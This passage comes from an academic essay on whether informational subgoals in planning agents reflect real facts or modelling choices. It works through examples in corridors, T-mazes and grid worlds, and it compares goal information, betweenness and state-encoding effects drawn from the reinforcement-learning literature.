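One way to separate the two readings is to ask whether two modellers who disagree about an input could settle the matter by studying the agent and its situation. The input is factual if they could, and arbitrary if they could settle it only by agreeing on a convention.

The same input can be factual for one agent and arbitrary for another. How often an office worker visits each room is a fact, as is the mix of tasks on which engineers trained a program. The agent in van Dijk's grid doesn't exist outside the simulation, so its goals are equally likely only because he made them so. An agent's body determines which moves it can make, but not always which moves in different places count as the same action. Its senses limit which states it can tell apart, but the modeller divides the floor into squares. Researchers can measure the energy an animal uses per bit, but they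 also need a conversion rate to compare that energy with the value of reaching a goal. The modeller also chooses the number of goal classes and how far a state must stand out to count as a subgoal.

An arbitrary input does no harm if changing it does not change the subgoals. Even a factual input can be worthless if the researcher infers it from the result it is supposed to explain. Suppose a researcher sees an animal pause at a junction, picks a goal distribution that makes the junction a subgoal, and then uses the subgoal to explain the pause. The explanation is circular unless separate evidence about the animal's goals supports that distribution.

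Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure has the same problem. It depends on where the system ends and its environment begins, on a timescale and on an initial probability distribution, and they acknowledge that these choices are "subjective". To make them more objectively, they propose selecting the values that give the most meaningful information. For goals, the equivalent would be selecting the distribution that requires the most goal information. This would favour goals that call for different actions, whether or not the agent ever has them. Their advice on timescales is closer to the test above. For humans, they suggest a range from about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, to about 100 years.

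### Where the readings disagree

On both readings, subgoals can change with the goal distribution. On the relational reading, only distributions that the agent might actually face are relevant, and the subgoals should follow its real mix of tasks. On the artefact reading, those distributions are no more relevant than any others, so a subgoal that disappears under a different distribution was only a product of the assumptions.

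The state encoding is a greater threat to the relational reading, because a modeller can describe the states differently without changing the agent, its tasks or its surroundings. If this changes the subgoals, a defender of the relational reading has to show that one of the descriptions is the agent's own, perhaps because it matches what the agent can perceive or remember.

Similarly, a subgoal that appears only when the information cost is high is a fact about the agent only if the agent really faces that cost. Finding a value of β that produces a clear map is not enough to show that it does.

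The relational reading also predicts that people or trained programs with different mixes of tasks in the same layout will treat different places as subgoals. The artefact reading gives no reason to expect this. However, confirming this prediction would not show that the agents were saving information, because saving planning effort can favour the same places.

The readings also differ over what the calculation explains. On the artefact reading, the calculation only shows the modeller what the assumptions imply. On the relational reading, it can explain why an agent with a particular body, surroundings and mix of goals divides its journeys where it does, but not why the agent has those goals.

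## What happens to the subgoals when the goal distribution changes

Van Dijk and colleagues, and van Dijk in his thesis, calculated goal information only for equally likely goals. The figures here for other distributions, for the corridor and for the simplified floor plans are therefore new calculations from their definitions. These calculations all assume that the agent performs perfectly.

### Changing the odds at a junction

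Suppose the goal in the T-shaped maze is at the end of the west arm with probability p and at the end of the east arm otherwise. The agent starts at the foot of the stem, and its turn at the junction reveals the goal completely. The information it needs there is therefore the entropy of the goal:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At odds of 50:50 this is 1 bit, at 90:10 it is 0.47 bits, and at 100:0 it is 0. The new goal information is 0 on every other square, whatever the odds. Changing the odds therefore lowers the peak without moving it, and the junction remains the only informational subgoal until one goal is certain. But a researcher who required a subgoal to stand out by half a bit would drop the junction at odds of about 89:11. (If information is expensive, an agent facing such odds may do best to ignore the goal and always turn the same way.)

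A bottleneck state does not depend on uncertainty about the goal. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) looks for a person's unstated subgoals among bottlenecks, the states that every route to a single goal must cross. To test a state, the method penalises the agent for passing through it and gives a small reward for reaching the goal. If the best policy still has a positive value, the agent can avoid the state, so it is not a bottleneck. When the west goal is certain, the junction is a bottleneck by this test, but so is every other square on the way.

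With more than two goals, changing the goals' probabilities can also change which decision needs the most information. Suppose again that each arm ends in a second fork, giving four goals. If they are equally likely, the agent needs 1 bit at the first junction on every journey, and 1 bit at each second fork on half of its journeys. If the two western goals instead have a probability of 45% each and the two eastern goals 5% each, the agent needs only 0.47 bits at the first junction. It still needs 1 bit at the western fork, which it reaches on 90% of its journeys, so that fork contributes 0.9 bits on average and the eastern fork contributes 0.1. Van Dijk's maps weight each square by how often the agent is there, so the highest peak would move from the first junction to the western fork, although the walls are the same. *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* rightly limits its claim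 to the current class of tasks.

The same applies to doorways. An agent's uncertainty about its goal has two parts, which room the goal is in and where it is within that room:

H(G) = H(room) + H(square | room)

Suppose all the goals are in one distant room with a single route to it. The first part is then 0, and the agent needs no goal information until it is near that room. The doorways along the route are still bottlenecks, but the agent doesn't load or discard goal information at them.

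### A peak without a landmark

In a corridor of five cells in a row, the agent can move only west or east. Wherever it is, the other four cells are equally likely to be the goal. From either end, every goal lies in the same direction, so the agent needs 0 bits. From the second or fourth cell, one goal lies on one side and three on the other, so it needs h(1/4), or 0.81 bits. From the middle cell, two goals lie on each side, so it needs 1 bit.

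The middle cell has a peak, although it differs from the cells next to it only in position. All three inner cells have two neighbours and two useful moves. Position has the same effect in the middle of van Dijk and colleagues' grid, but there it is mixed with the effects of doors and walls.

The location of the corridor's peak depends on the goal distribution. The need at each cell depends only on how the goal probability of the other cells divides between west and east, and it is highest where the two sides are closest to equal. If the easternmost cell has a goal probability of 60% and the others 10% each, the needs from west to east become 0, 0.50, 0.76, 0.92 and 0 bits, and the peak moves to the fourth cell.

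Making the corridor longer does not solve the problem. Hyeon and colleagues use a line of integers with no ends, on which the best move depends only on the direction of the goal. Infinitely many cells cannot all be equally likely goals, so whatever distribution the modeller chooses, the goal almost always lies on one side of any cell far enough out. The need therefore falls towards 0 in both directions, and the goal distribution determines where it peaks in between.

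New goal information removes most of this artefact. An agent that has taken one step east keeps going east until it reaches its goal, so its later moves use only the goal information that its first move already used. New goal information is therefore 0 in every cell from the second step onwards.

The first step is an exception because no step comes before it, so all the information it uses is new. If journeys are equally likely to start in any cell, the average new information per move in the five cells is 0, 0.32, 0.33, 0.32 and 0 bits, which is almost flat between the ends. But multiplying these values by the share of moves made in each cell, as on van Dijk's maps, brings back the original profile at a tenth of its height. To remove the peak completely, a researcher has to leave out the first step of each journey. The peak at the junction in the T-shaped maze remains after this correction,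 because an agent that starts at the foot reaches the junction after three moves and needs one new bit of information there.

### Counting rooms by counting goals

The goal distribution also affects van Dijk's method for choosing the number of goal classes. When each goal belongs to exactly one of k classes, his score is

H(C) / log₂ k

where H(C) is the entropy of the classes, so it rewards classes of equal probability.

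This explains the result for van Dijk's asymmetric six-room world, where seven classes score best. The seventh class comes from splitting the large north-eastern room in two, which he observes makes the classes more uniform in size. In a simplified floor plan, five rooms have the same area, the sixth is twice as large, and every square is equally likely to be the goal. One class per room scores 0.98. Splitting the large room in half gives seven equal classes and a score of 1, although no wall or door divides that room.

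Suppose instead that the six rooms are equally likely, and that the squares within each room share its probability equally. One class per room now scores 1, and splitting the large room lowers the score to 0.98. Both distributions are uniform, one over squares and the other over rooms, but the first favours seven regions and the second favours six. When squares are equally likely, the probability of an area also depends on how finely the modeller divides it, since an area cut into more squares receives more of the probability.

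Less even distributions have a larger effect. If one of six rooms holds half the goals and each of the others holds a tenth, then

H(C) = 0.5 × log₂ 2 + 5 × 0.1 × log₂ 10 = 2.16 bits

and one class per room scores 2.16 / 2.58 = 0.84. Ten classes with equal probability would score 1, with the busy room cut into five. So would two classes, one for the busy room and one for everything else. The score alone gives no reason to prefer ten classes to two.

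A defender of the relational reading could accept finer divisions in the busy room. An agent that spends half its time pursuing goals there has good reason to distinguish those goals carefully, and the information bottleneck allows for this by weighting each goal's errors by the goal's probability. But the resulting classes would depend on how often the agent pursues each goal as well as on the building.

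The borders between classes can move for the same reason. In the maze with four goals, grouping the goals by arm ties with pairing each western goal with an eastern one if the goals are equally likely and every journey starts at the foot. When the western goals have a probability of 45% each and the eastern goals 5% each, the pairs become the better grouping. Grouping by arm then keeps only 0.47 bits per journey, because the agent could already guess which arm it needed, while the pairs still keep the full bit that it uses at the second forks.

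### Weighting journeys by task

Betweenness, the measure that Şimşek and Barto use to find subgoals, is a useful comparison because it starts from paths instead of information. The score of a state v is

B(v) = Σ (σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ) wₛₜ

where σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and wₛₜ is the weight of the pair. Neither s nor t may be v. Setting wₛₜ to the probability that the agent has to travel from s to t turns B(v) into the share of journeys that pass through v, as long as the agent chooses equally among the shortest paths.

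In the corridor, betweenness has the same artefact as goal information. With a weight of 1 for every pair, the cells score 0, 6, 8, 6 and 0. If starts are equally likely and the easternmost cell is the goal 60% of the time, the peak again moves from the third cell to the fourth.

| Measure | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal information in bits, equal odds | 0 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |
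| Goal information in bits, 60% on cell 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Betweenness, equal weights | 0 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Betweenness, 60% on cell 5 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0 |

In the T-shaped maze, if all journeys run from the foot to the ends of the two arms, they all pass through the junction, so its betweenness is 1 whatever the odds of each goal. But the two stem squares above the foot also score 1, so betweenness does not distinguish them from the junction. It does if every pair of squares has equal weight, because the junction then scores 32 and the next highest square scores 20. Goal information picks out the junction even with only the two goals, but its value there depends on their odds.

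Şimşek and Barto mostly used equal weights, but in noughts and crosses they gave a weight of 1 to paths that ended in a win for the agent and 0 to all others. The highest-scoring position then offered two ways to set up a fork, a position with two chances to win on the next turn. With equal weights, paths to a loss would have counted as much as paths to a win.

Their learning experiments give some evidence that the weights need not be exact. In the two-room grid, they drew the goals uniformly from all the states, which matched the equal weights, and the resulting skills helped more than skills built around random subgoals. The skills also helped in a taxi task where passengers travelled only between four squares, even though the weights were still equal. Because the comparison was with random subgoals, it does not show how much better the agent would have done with weights that matched the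 passengers' journeys.

McNamee, Wolpert and Lengyel (2016), in *Efficient state-space modularization for planning*, also use goals to weight journeys, but they measure information differently. They divide a world into modules so that an agent can plan first across the modules and then within each one. The quantity they try to reduce is based on the expected description length of planning, which without modules is

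L = Σ P(s) P(g) L(s,g)

where L(s,g) is the average number of bits needed to specify a path from s to g that the planner finds. The planner in their calculations searches at random, choosing each available action with equal probability.

McNamee and colleagues' best division of a T-shaped maze makes the junction a separate module, which agrees with the goal-information measure. But in a world with two large rooms, their best division splits each room in two, giving four modules. They explain that dividing even a fairly uniform space into equal parts reduces the complexity of planning. Van Dijk's score also splits undivided rooms, but for a different reason.

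The junction remains important even when the goal is certain, because the planner searches at random. McNamee and colleagues measure a state's contribution to planning by multiplying the expected number of visits by the uncertainty of the next move. At a junction with three exits, that uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, even when there is only one possible goal. The goal distribution changes how often the search passes through the junction but not the number of bits per visit. The measure is therefore less sensitive to the goal probabilities than goal information is, but it assumes random search. McNamee and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic planner might need different modules.

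### Taking the worst case

One reply to all these examples is to remove the goal distribution from the calculation. Instead of choosing one, the modeller can calculate the most goal information that any distribution would require at each state:

max over p(g) of I(G;A|S=s)

If each goal has only one best move from s, this equals the logarithm of the number of different best moves. Every inner cell of the corridor then needs 1 bit, since some goals require a move west and others a move east. The ends still need 0 bits, but there is no longer a peak in the middle. In the T-shaped maze, if any square may be the goal, the junction has three different best moves and still stands out, needing log₂ 3 bits compared with 1 bit for the inner squares of the stem and arms.

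A theorem gives this worst case a natural interpretation. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to agents that learn skills before they know what rewards they will face. For goals and actions, the theorem reads

max over p(g) of I(G;A|S=s) = min over q(a) of max over g of D( π(a|s,g) ‖ q(a) )

where q(a) is a default distribution of actions that ignores the goal and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The left side is the most information that any goal distribution can require. The right side measures how far the agent must depart from its default for the most demanding goal, once it has chosen the default that makes this departure as small as possible. In an inner cell of the corridor, the best default is to go each way half the time, and every goal then requires a departure of 1 bit.

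The worst case replaces the assumed goal distribution with the one that maximises the information measure. In an inner cell of the corridor, that distribution gives half the probability to one goal on the west side and half to one on the east. Eysenbach and colleagues describe the same pattern in learned skills. The skills with positive probability all lie equally far from the average, and any closer skill has a probability of 0. On van Dijk's main floor plan, which has about 675 possible goals, the maximum at a square on the open floor can be reached with just the four neighbouring squares as goals, each of which requires a different move. The calculation therefore gives the most weight to the goals that are hardest to serve with a single habit, even if the agent never has them.

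The worst distribution can also vary from state to state. In the corridor, giving each end half the probability is the worst case for every inner cell at once. In an empty room, no distribution is the worst case for both of two squares that touch only at a corner, away from the walls. The worst case for each square puts a quarter of the probability in each direction, straight north, east, south and west of it, and only two squares are in line with both. A modeller who wants one distribution for a whole journey has to decide what it should maximise. Suppose the west arm of a maze leads to one goal and the east arm leads to a fork with two. The junction needs the most information, 1 bit, when the west goal has a probability of one half. The whole journey needs the most when each goal has a probability of one third, but the junction then needs only 0.92 bits.

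Doorways are a bigger problem for this approach. A square on the open floor has four best moves, one for each neighbouring goal, so its worst case is 2 bits. A doorway has only two useful moves, so its worst case is 1 bit, the same as in the corner of a room. The square in front of a doorway needs 2 bits, which is more than other squares along the same wall but no more than the open floor. Taking the worst case therefore still identifies junctions in narrow mazes as subgoals, but not the doorways that motivated much of the work on subgoals.

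Whether the worst case is appropriate depends on what limits the agent. If the agent uses energy for each bit it processes, its total energy use depends on its actual mix of goals, and a very demanding goal that almost never arises adds little. If it has a channel of fixed capacity and must always perform perfectly, the channel has to be large enough for the most demanding choice, however rare. The energy argument for information parsimony therefore supports using the average. Eysenbach and colleagues similarly contrast meta-learning, which typically looks at average performance and assumes access to a distribution of training tasks, with preparing for a completely unknown reward function. Their worst-case guarantee assumes an idealised way of adapting to the new reward, which they describe as somewhat unrealistic.

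### Estimating the distribution from tasks

A modeller can also replace an assumed distribution with a sample of tasks. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for options that are useful across a small set of source tasks, because the later tasks are not known in advance. Ideally, the source tasks represent the whole domain. That they do is still an assumption about goals, but a researcher can check it as further tasks arrive. Şimşek and Barto describe how a sample can mislead, since methods that learn from successful paths to a single goal miss bottlenecks that are not on the way there. As other methods add tasks with different start and end points, their subgoals become more like those found by betweenness.

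*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) tries to keep options independent of the task at the start of learning. Its agent, Wayfarer, trains its options with rewards derived from a learned representation, before it encounters informative rewards from the game. Methods that derive options from task rewards have nothing to learn from when those rewards are rare. Wayfarer's options still come to depend on the task once it finds game rewards, because these affect which options it chooses, and its choices determine the experience from which it goes on learning them.

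A sample rarely determines the goal distribution exactly, so a modeller can repeat the calculation for every distribution that the sample makes plausible. If the probability of the west goal in the T-shaped maze could be anywhere between 30% and 70%, the agent needs at least 0.88 bits of new goal information at the junction throughout that range, and none at any other square. If the evidence about the corridor allows both equal odds and a 60% probability for the easternmost cell, the peak could be in either the third or the fourth cell, and the modeller has no good reason to call either a subgoal.

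## What happens when states and actions are described differently

A modeller who keeps the goals and their odds fixed can still change how the model describes everything else. The four moves can have different names in each square, for example, and a room can consist of a few large squares or many small ones. None of this alters the building or the agent, which makes the description a hard test for the relational reading. Some changes of description provably make no difference to informational subgoals, while others can create a subgoal, move it or remove it. (The small worked examples are again new calculations for an agent that performs perfectly.)

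### Changing the names

Mutual information is a sum over pairs of values:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

This sum depends on the values x and y only through their probabilities. Renaming the states or goals one-to-one can therefore reorder its terms but cannot change its total. The same holds for conditional mutual information.

Action names need more care, because a modeller can change them separately in each state. An action called "north" might lead north from one square and west from the next. Polani (2011), in *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden*, describes such a change by a permutation σₛ for each state s, so that action a now has the effect that σₛ(a) had before. Relevant goal information is an average over states:

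I(G;A|S) = Σ p(s) I(G;A|S=s)

Within a single state, σₛ renames the actions one-to-one, so every term in this average stays the same. Each policy has a counterpart under the new names that makes the same moves, earns the same reward and uses the same amount of goal information. The minimum over policies is therefore unchanged for any trade-off weight β. For example, the agent needs 1 bit of goal information at the junction of the T-shaped maze, whatever the exits are called.

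Information about the state has no such protection. It can be written as

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

The second term is an average over single states and does not change. The first is the uncertainty about the action when the state is unknown, and it depends on how often each action name occurs across all states. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in any of four cells in a row, and its goal lies beyond the east end. It always chooses "east", so H(A) = 0 and it needs no information about its position. If the modeller swaps the names of the two moves in every second cell, the agent has to choose "east" in two cells and "west" in the other two, so it needs 1 bit to walk exactly as before. The same argument applies to I(S;A|G), the state information that an agent uses when it already knows its goal, and to the decision information in *A space of goals*, which compares the agent's choices with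 its average choice of actions.

The proof for goal information allows action names to depend on the state but not on the goal. If the modeller calls the moves at the junction "towards the goal" and "away from the goal", the agent always chooses the first and I(G;A|S) falls to 0. The agent still has to know where its goal is to carry out that action, but I(G;A|S) no longer counts this knowledge because it is part of the action's definition.

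### Renaming and the agent's past

New goal information also depends on the agent's past, which means its earlier actions in the 2010 paper and both its earlier states and actions in the thesis. Renaming the actions separately in each state can change the 2010 measure. It does not change the thesis's measure, because histories that include both states and actions are still renamed one-to-one.

In a corridor of five cells, the goal is equally likely to be at either end, and the agent starts in the second or fourth cell with equal probability. Half of its journeys cross the middle cell. An agent that arrives there by moving east is going to the east end, and one that arrives by moving west is going to the west end, so its next move reveals nothing new about the goal and both formulas give 0 bits. If the two moves swap names in the fourth cell only, an agent coming from there has also just taken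 an action called "east", so the names of past actions no longer distinguish the two cases. The 2010 formula then gives 1 bit at the middle cell, an apparent subgoal created entirely by the names, while the thesis's formula still gives 0.

This problem does not affect the map that van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010. With consistent compass names, anyone who knows the present square and the past actions can trace the route backwards, because an agent that performs perfectly never walks into a wall. The two formulas also agree whenever every journey starts from the same known square and the moves are deterministic.

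Adding detail to the state can change how much goal information an agent needs. In the same corridor, if the state is just the agent's cell, the agent needs 1 bit of goal information in the middle. If the state also records its last move, the agent needs none, because that move already shows which way it is going. The thesis's measure of new goal information is 0 under both descriptions. This measure stays the same whenever the added detail is already determined by the agent's history, provided the agent keeps the same policy. That is a good reason to prefer it to the total, I(G;A|S), when looking for subgoals.

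### Shuffled names

Polani tested the effect of action names on an open grid of 11 by 11 squares. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step and has a single goal in the north-east corner. From most squares, north and east are equally good, so the agent can choose between them at random. It needs to know its position only along the two walls that meet at the goal, where just one move is good. Of the 120 squares outside the goal, 20 lie along these walls. At 1 bit each, they give an average of 0.167 bits over the 120 squares, close to the 0.166 that Polani reports.

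Polani then shuffled the action names at random in each square, once, before the agent learned its policy. The best routes still took an average of 10.1 steps, but the agent needed more than 1.1 bits per decision to follow them. The difference was greatest for an agent with no information about its position. It took more than 222 steps to reach the corner with shuffled names, compared with about 14.5 with consistent names, when it could choose north or east at random and the walls guided it there.

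The extra cost has an upper limit that does not depend on how the names fall. Compare the agent's choices with a default that gives each of the four names a probability of 1/4. If a square has k equally good moves and the agent chooses evenly among them, its choice there departs from the default by log₂(4/k) bits. The average of these departures can't be less than I(S;A), so it is a ceiling on the information needed. On Polani's grid, 100 squares have two good moves and 20 have one, which gives

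(100 × 1 + 20 × 2) / 120 = 1.17 bits

The shuffled names came close to this limit.

Riegler, Polani and Steuber (2021), in *Embodiment and Its Influence on Informational Costs of Decision Density*, varied the share of squares with changed names, which they call the world's "twistedness". They used a 5 by 5 grid, with all squares equally likely, and four different goals: any square along the northern border, any square on a line through the centre, one corner, and the central square. For each level of twistedness, they averaged over many random sets of names. They also ran versions in which the agent could use scripts, fixed sequences of moves that it starts with one decision and completes without checking its position.

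| Goal | State information, consistent names | Ceiling for any names | Consistent names, with scripts and a charge per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern border | 0 | 1.60 | 0 |
| Centre line | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Corner | 0.25 | 1.28 | 0.66 |
| Central square | 1.28 | 1.28 | 2.14 |

The first and last columns, in bits per decision, come from Riegler and colleagues, and the ceilings for single moves follow from the formula above. (For the corner, the definition gives 0.32 bits instead of the reported 0.25, since 8 of the 25 squares need 1 bit each.)

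Riegler and colleagues found that as more names changed, the information needed rose for the first three goals but fell for the central square. They conclude that the obvious names are not always the best ones. For the central square, consistent compass names already put the information needed at its ceiling, so shuffling them can only lower it. They also found that in fully twisted worlds the two goals made of five squares are equally hard to reach, as are the two made of a single square, because each pair has the same ceiling.

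A modeller can also name actions to suit the goal. If one good move in every square is called "north", an agent that always chooses "north" takes a shortest path from anywhere and needs no state information. Riegler and colleagues call this a perfect twist. Changing only the action names can therefore make the information needed in the central square as low as 0 bits or as high as 1.28 bits.

These experiments measure information about the agent's position, so they do not show that informational subgoals move when the action names change. The proof rules that out for an agent penalized only for using information about its goal. But the 2010 paper and the thesis also include an agent penalized for using information about both its goal and its position. This agent has a reason to prefer routes along which the same action name stays correct. When several routes are equally short, the names can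 therefore determine which one it takes, and so where its routes to two different goals separate.

Whether this is a problem for the relational reading depends on whether the agent has its own action names. Polani argues that an agent with a body "takes its actions with it", so an action should have roughly the same effect everywhere. An animal's equivalent of an action name might be a pattern of muscle commands, which researchers could record and compare across places. Watching the animal's route would not be enough. Riegler and colleagues give the example of two hikers who follow the same path, one with a map and compass and the other by reading signposts. An observer who saw only their footprints could not tell which hiker used which method.

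### Changing what counts as one move

Scripts change when the agent has to choose, as well as how its moves are named. When decisions had no cost, adding scripts did not change the state information needed for any of Riegler and colleagues' four goals. When each decision had the same cost as a step, the agent had to use scripts to make fewer decisions. It then needed more information per decision for the two single-square goals, because it had to know its position more precisely before committing to a whole sequence of moves.

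The same change can move an informational subgoal. In the T-shaped maze, suppose the agent's actions include two five-move scripts that go up the stem and into either the west or the east arm. If each decision has a cost, the agent's best choice is to start one of these scripts at the foot, so it needs its 1 bit of goal information there instead of at the junction. Riegler and colleagues model scripts on movements such as a cat's final leap, which misses if the prey moves unexpectedly. The earlier decision point is real for an animal that cannot correct a movement once it has begun, but it would be a mistake in a model of a robot that looks around after every step.

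The choice of basic moves can have the same effect, even without scripts. Suppose an agent on an open floor has two equally likely goals, one four squares north of its start and the other three squares north and three east. The agent puts off using goal information as long as it can without taking a longer route.

- If it can make only the four compass moves, it goes three squares north before it has to choose. The informational subgoal is the square just south of the first goal.
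- If it can also move diagonally, and every move costs 1, it goes two squares diagonally to the north-east. This is still on a shortest route to both goals, because it can return diagonally to the north-west. The subgoal is the square two north and two east of the start.
- If a diagonal move costs √2, in proportion to its length, there is only one shortest route to each goal. The agent has to choose before its first step, so the subgoal is the starting square.

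For a chess king, the second description is correct. For a person crossing a hall, the third is the closest of the three, and the first would put the decision in the wrong place. A grid is often just a convenient stand-in for continuous ground, and a modeller who uses one should check that the subgoals survive a different set of moves. In the T-shaped maze, adding diagonal moves cannot shift the decision by more than a square, because the walls leave so little room for alternative routes. (It may shift it by one if the agent can cut the corner into an arm.)

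### A grouping that ignores walls

Van Dijk's first method of clustering goals compares the actions that different goals require in the same state. Renaming the actions separately in each state does not affect these comparisons, so the goal classes that roughly match the rooms do not depend on action names. His second clustering method does depend on action names.

The second method keeps a different kind of information. Someone looking for an office on a staircase has to compare the current floor with the target floor before knowing whether to go up or down. Even a rough idea of the target makes the current floor more informative. Van Dijk therefore looks for classes C that preserve as much as possible of

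I(S;A|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|S,C)

This is the amount of information the agent's position gives about its action once the class of its goal is known. In a world with nine rooms, Van Dijk computed groupings of goals into four, five, six and seven classes. The resulting regions spread across walls into neighbouring rooms and lie roughly evenly around the centre of the world, which gets a small region of its own when there are enough classes. He interprets them as a global frame of reference that gives the general direction of a goal without accounting for local obstacles.

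He warns that this frame depends strongly on the available actions. A region in the north-east is useful to an agent that has separate actions for going north and going east, and differently defined actions would probably produce different regions. Even renaming the actions can change the regions, because H(A|C) pools the actions chosen in different states.

Renaming actions can change which grouping of goals keeps the most information, even in a five-cell corridor. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be the first, third or fifth cell, and the agent is equally likely to be in the second or fourth, whatever its goal. When each move has the same name in both of the agent's possible cells, the best division into two classes groups the two ends and leaves the middle cell on its own. This keeps 0.33 bits, compared with 0.21 for grouping the middle with either end. If the modeller swaps the names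 of the two moves in the fourth cell, grouping the middle with either end keeps 0.54 bits, and grouping the two ends keeps none. The first clustering method groups the middle with one of the ends under both sets of names.

Van Dijk's two groupings of the same kind of world therefore differ in how much they depend on the action labels. The grouping that follows the rooms is robust to renaming actions, though it still depends on the goal distribution. The grouping that ignores the rooms depends on a particular set of directions as well as on the world, so a defender of the relational reading would have to show that the agent really uses those directions.

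### Cutting a room into smaller squares

Dividing states more finely is different from renaming them, because it can change their probabilities. Suppose six rooms each contain n equally likely squares, so that one class per room gets van Dijk's top clustering score of 1. Now the modeller divides one room into squares a quarter of the size, perhaps because a more detailed plan of it is available. That room has 4n of the 9n squares, so it holds 4/9 of the goals and each of the others holds 1/9. The entropy of the rooms becomes

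H(C) = (4/9) log₂(9/4) + 5 × (1/9) log₂ 9 = 2.28 bits

and one class per room scores 2.28 / 2.58 = 0.88. No wall has moved, and the modeller has called the distribution "uniform" both times.

The finer squares are half as wide, so crossing the room also takes twice as many steps. If each step has a cost of 1, an agent that used to walk through the room might now go round it, so its routes could stop passing through the room's doorways.

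This is a version of an old problem with the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should have equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. Choosing the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle gives 1/3. Choosing its distance from the centre at random gives 1/2, and choosing its midpoint at random within the circle gives 1/4. The answers differ because an even distribution over endpoints, distances or midpoints is not even over the other two. Similarly, an even distribution over squares depends on where the modeller draws the lines.

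There is a simple repair for the floor plan. When the modeller divides a square, the new squares can share its old probability, and the charge for crossing them can add up to the old charge. One class per room then scores 1 again. The effect on goal information follows from the chain rule. If G is the old goal square and G′ is the smaller square within it, then

I(G′;A|S) = I(G;A|S) + I(G′;A|S,G)

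The last term is 0 in any state where all the small squares within each old square require the same move. Dividing a distant room more finely therefore doesn't increase the goal information the agent needs in such a state. Inside that room, the agent may need more because it now has to reach a more exact place.

Sharing out the probability in this way weights goals by floor area. The physicist Edwin Jaynes defended a similar solution to Bertrand's problem, arguing that the answer should not change when the circle is moved or resized. Only 1/2 meets that condition. Weighting by area likewise gives the same distribution wherever the grid lines fall. But the distribution can still be wrong, because people do not go to places in proportion to their area. A small kitchen may get more visits than a large hall. A record of how often the agent goes to each room is a better basis for the goal distribution,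 and it gives the same total for each room however finely the modeller divides it.

### Deriving the states from the goals

*States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2023) gives a more ambitious reply to the encoding objection. It proposes that an agent's states come from its goals, so the modeller should not choose them. The paper defines an experience as a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Two distributions belong to the same state if the goal ranks them equally. The paper calls these states "telic", from the Greek word for an end or purpose.

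In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) illustrate the idea with a walk to a park. If the walker only wants to get there, all six possible routes are equivalent and form a single state. If the walker also wants coffee, the routes that pass a favourite café form one state and the rest form another. Some routes pass the café whichever goal the walker has, but only the second goal gives the walker a reason to represent that difference.

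This tells the modeller which details to leave out, which removes some of the freedom behind the encoding objection. But it does not fit easily into the calculation of goal information. If each goal has its own set of states, the state can reveal the goal, and the informational subgoals disappear, as they do when a modeller writes the goal into the state. The modeller would need one set of states for all the goals, perhaps by treating two experiences as equivalent only if they are equivalent under every goal. For someone who sometimes wants coffee and sometimes doesn't, this leaves the two classes of routes. Adding the goal of posting a letter on the way could produce four classes. The states would then depend on which goals are possible but not on how likely each one is.

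A second difficulty is that telic states group whole experiences by how well they serve a goal, so "routes that pass the café" is a state but the street corner where the walker turns towards it is not. Finding that corner still requires a description of what the walker can see and do along the way. Amir and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that their approach "shifts the burden" from explaining states to explaining observations and actions, which they take as given. They suggest that goals may explain these too, citing research on how motivation affects perception.

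Amir and colleagues' analysis of rats shows how much the given observations can matter. The rats smelled an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells, which delivered different amounts of sugar solution after different delays. The researchers assumed that a rat's goal was a weighted sum of three preferences, for larger amounts, shorter delays and the right-hand side, and found the weights that best matched each animal's behaviour. Compared with simulated animals that chose at random, the rats had larger weights for amount and delay, but not for side. This is evidence that researchers can estimate goals from behaviour instead of assuming them. But the analysis could only find preferences among distinctions the researchers had already listed, such as "big amount" and "short delay".

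Van Dijk's thesis derives states from tasks in another way. In its model of sensor evolution, an agent moves on a 7-by-7 grid whose opposite edges join up, with three squares that are costly to enter. For one task, Van Dijk finds the policy that needs the least information about position, and then the coarsest sensor that supports that policy. The agent treats squares that the sensor does not distinguish as a single state. A sensor built for one task still allowed near-optimal performance on a group of others, so the same states can serve more than one goal. However, Van Dijk finds the policy by minimising I(S;A), which depends on action names, so shuffling the names as Polani did could change which squares the agent treats as the same.

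Deriving states from goals can make the explanation circular, depending on how the goals are specified. In van Dijk's grid worlds, a goal is a square to reach, so the modeller needs the squares before stating the goals, and deriving the squares from those goals would be circular. Amir and colleagues avoid this by stating goals in terms of observations and actions. The modeller then starts with the agent's senses and movements, uses them to state its goals, derives the states from the goals, and only then derives any subgoals. This is not circular as long as the evidence about the senses and movements is independent of the subgoals.

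The circularity can return if the goals themselves need explaining. The 2025 paper points out that an agent can't use its values to choose a goal if the goal determines those values. Appealing to a higher-level preference raises the same question. Amir and colleagues propose stopping this regress by judging a goal partly by the states it produces, since some properties of a set of states may be desirable whatever the goal. At the start of a chess game, for example, checkmate is too distant to guide a player's moves, while the goal of developing the pieces distinguishes between positions in a more usable way. This may explain well why players adopt such goals. But if a researcher selects goals because they produce convenient states, that convenience is no longer evidence that the agent has those goals.

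Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, turn this criterion into an algorithm that creates intermediate states, which resemble subgoals. They call a set of states telic-controllable if the agent can reach every state from its default policy π₀ through a finite number of policy changes, each no larger than

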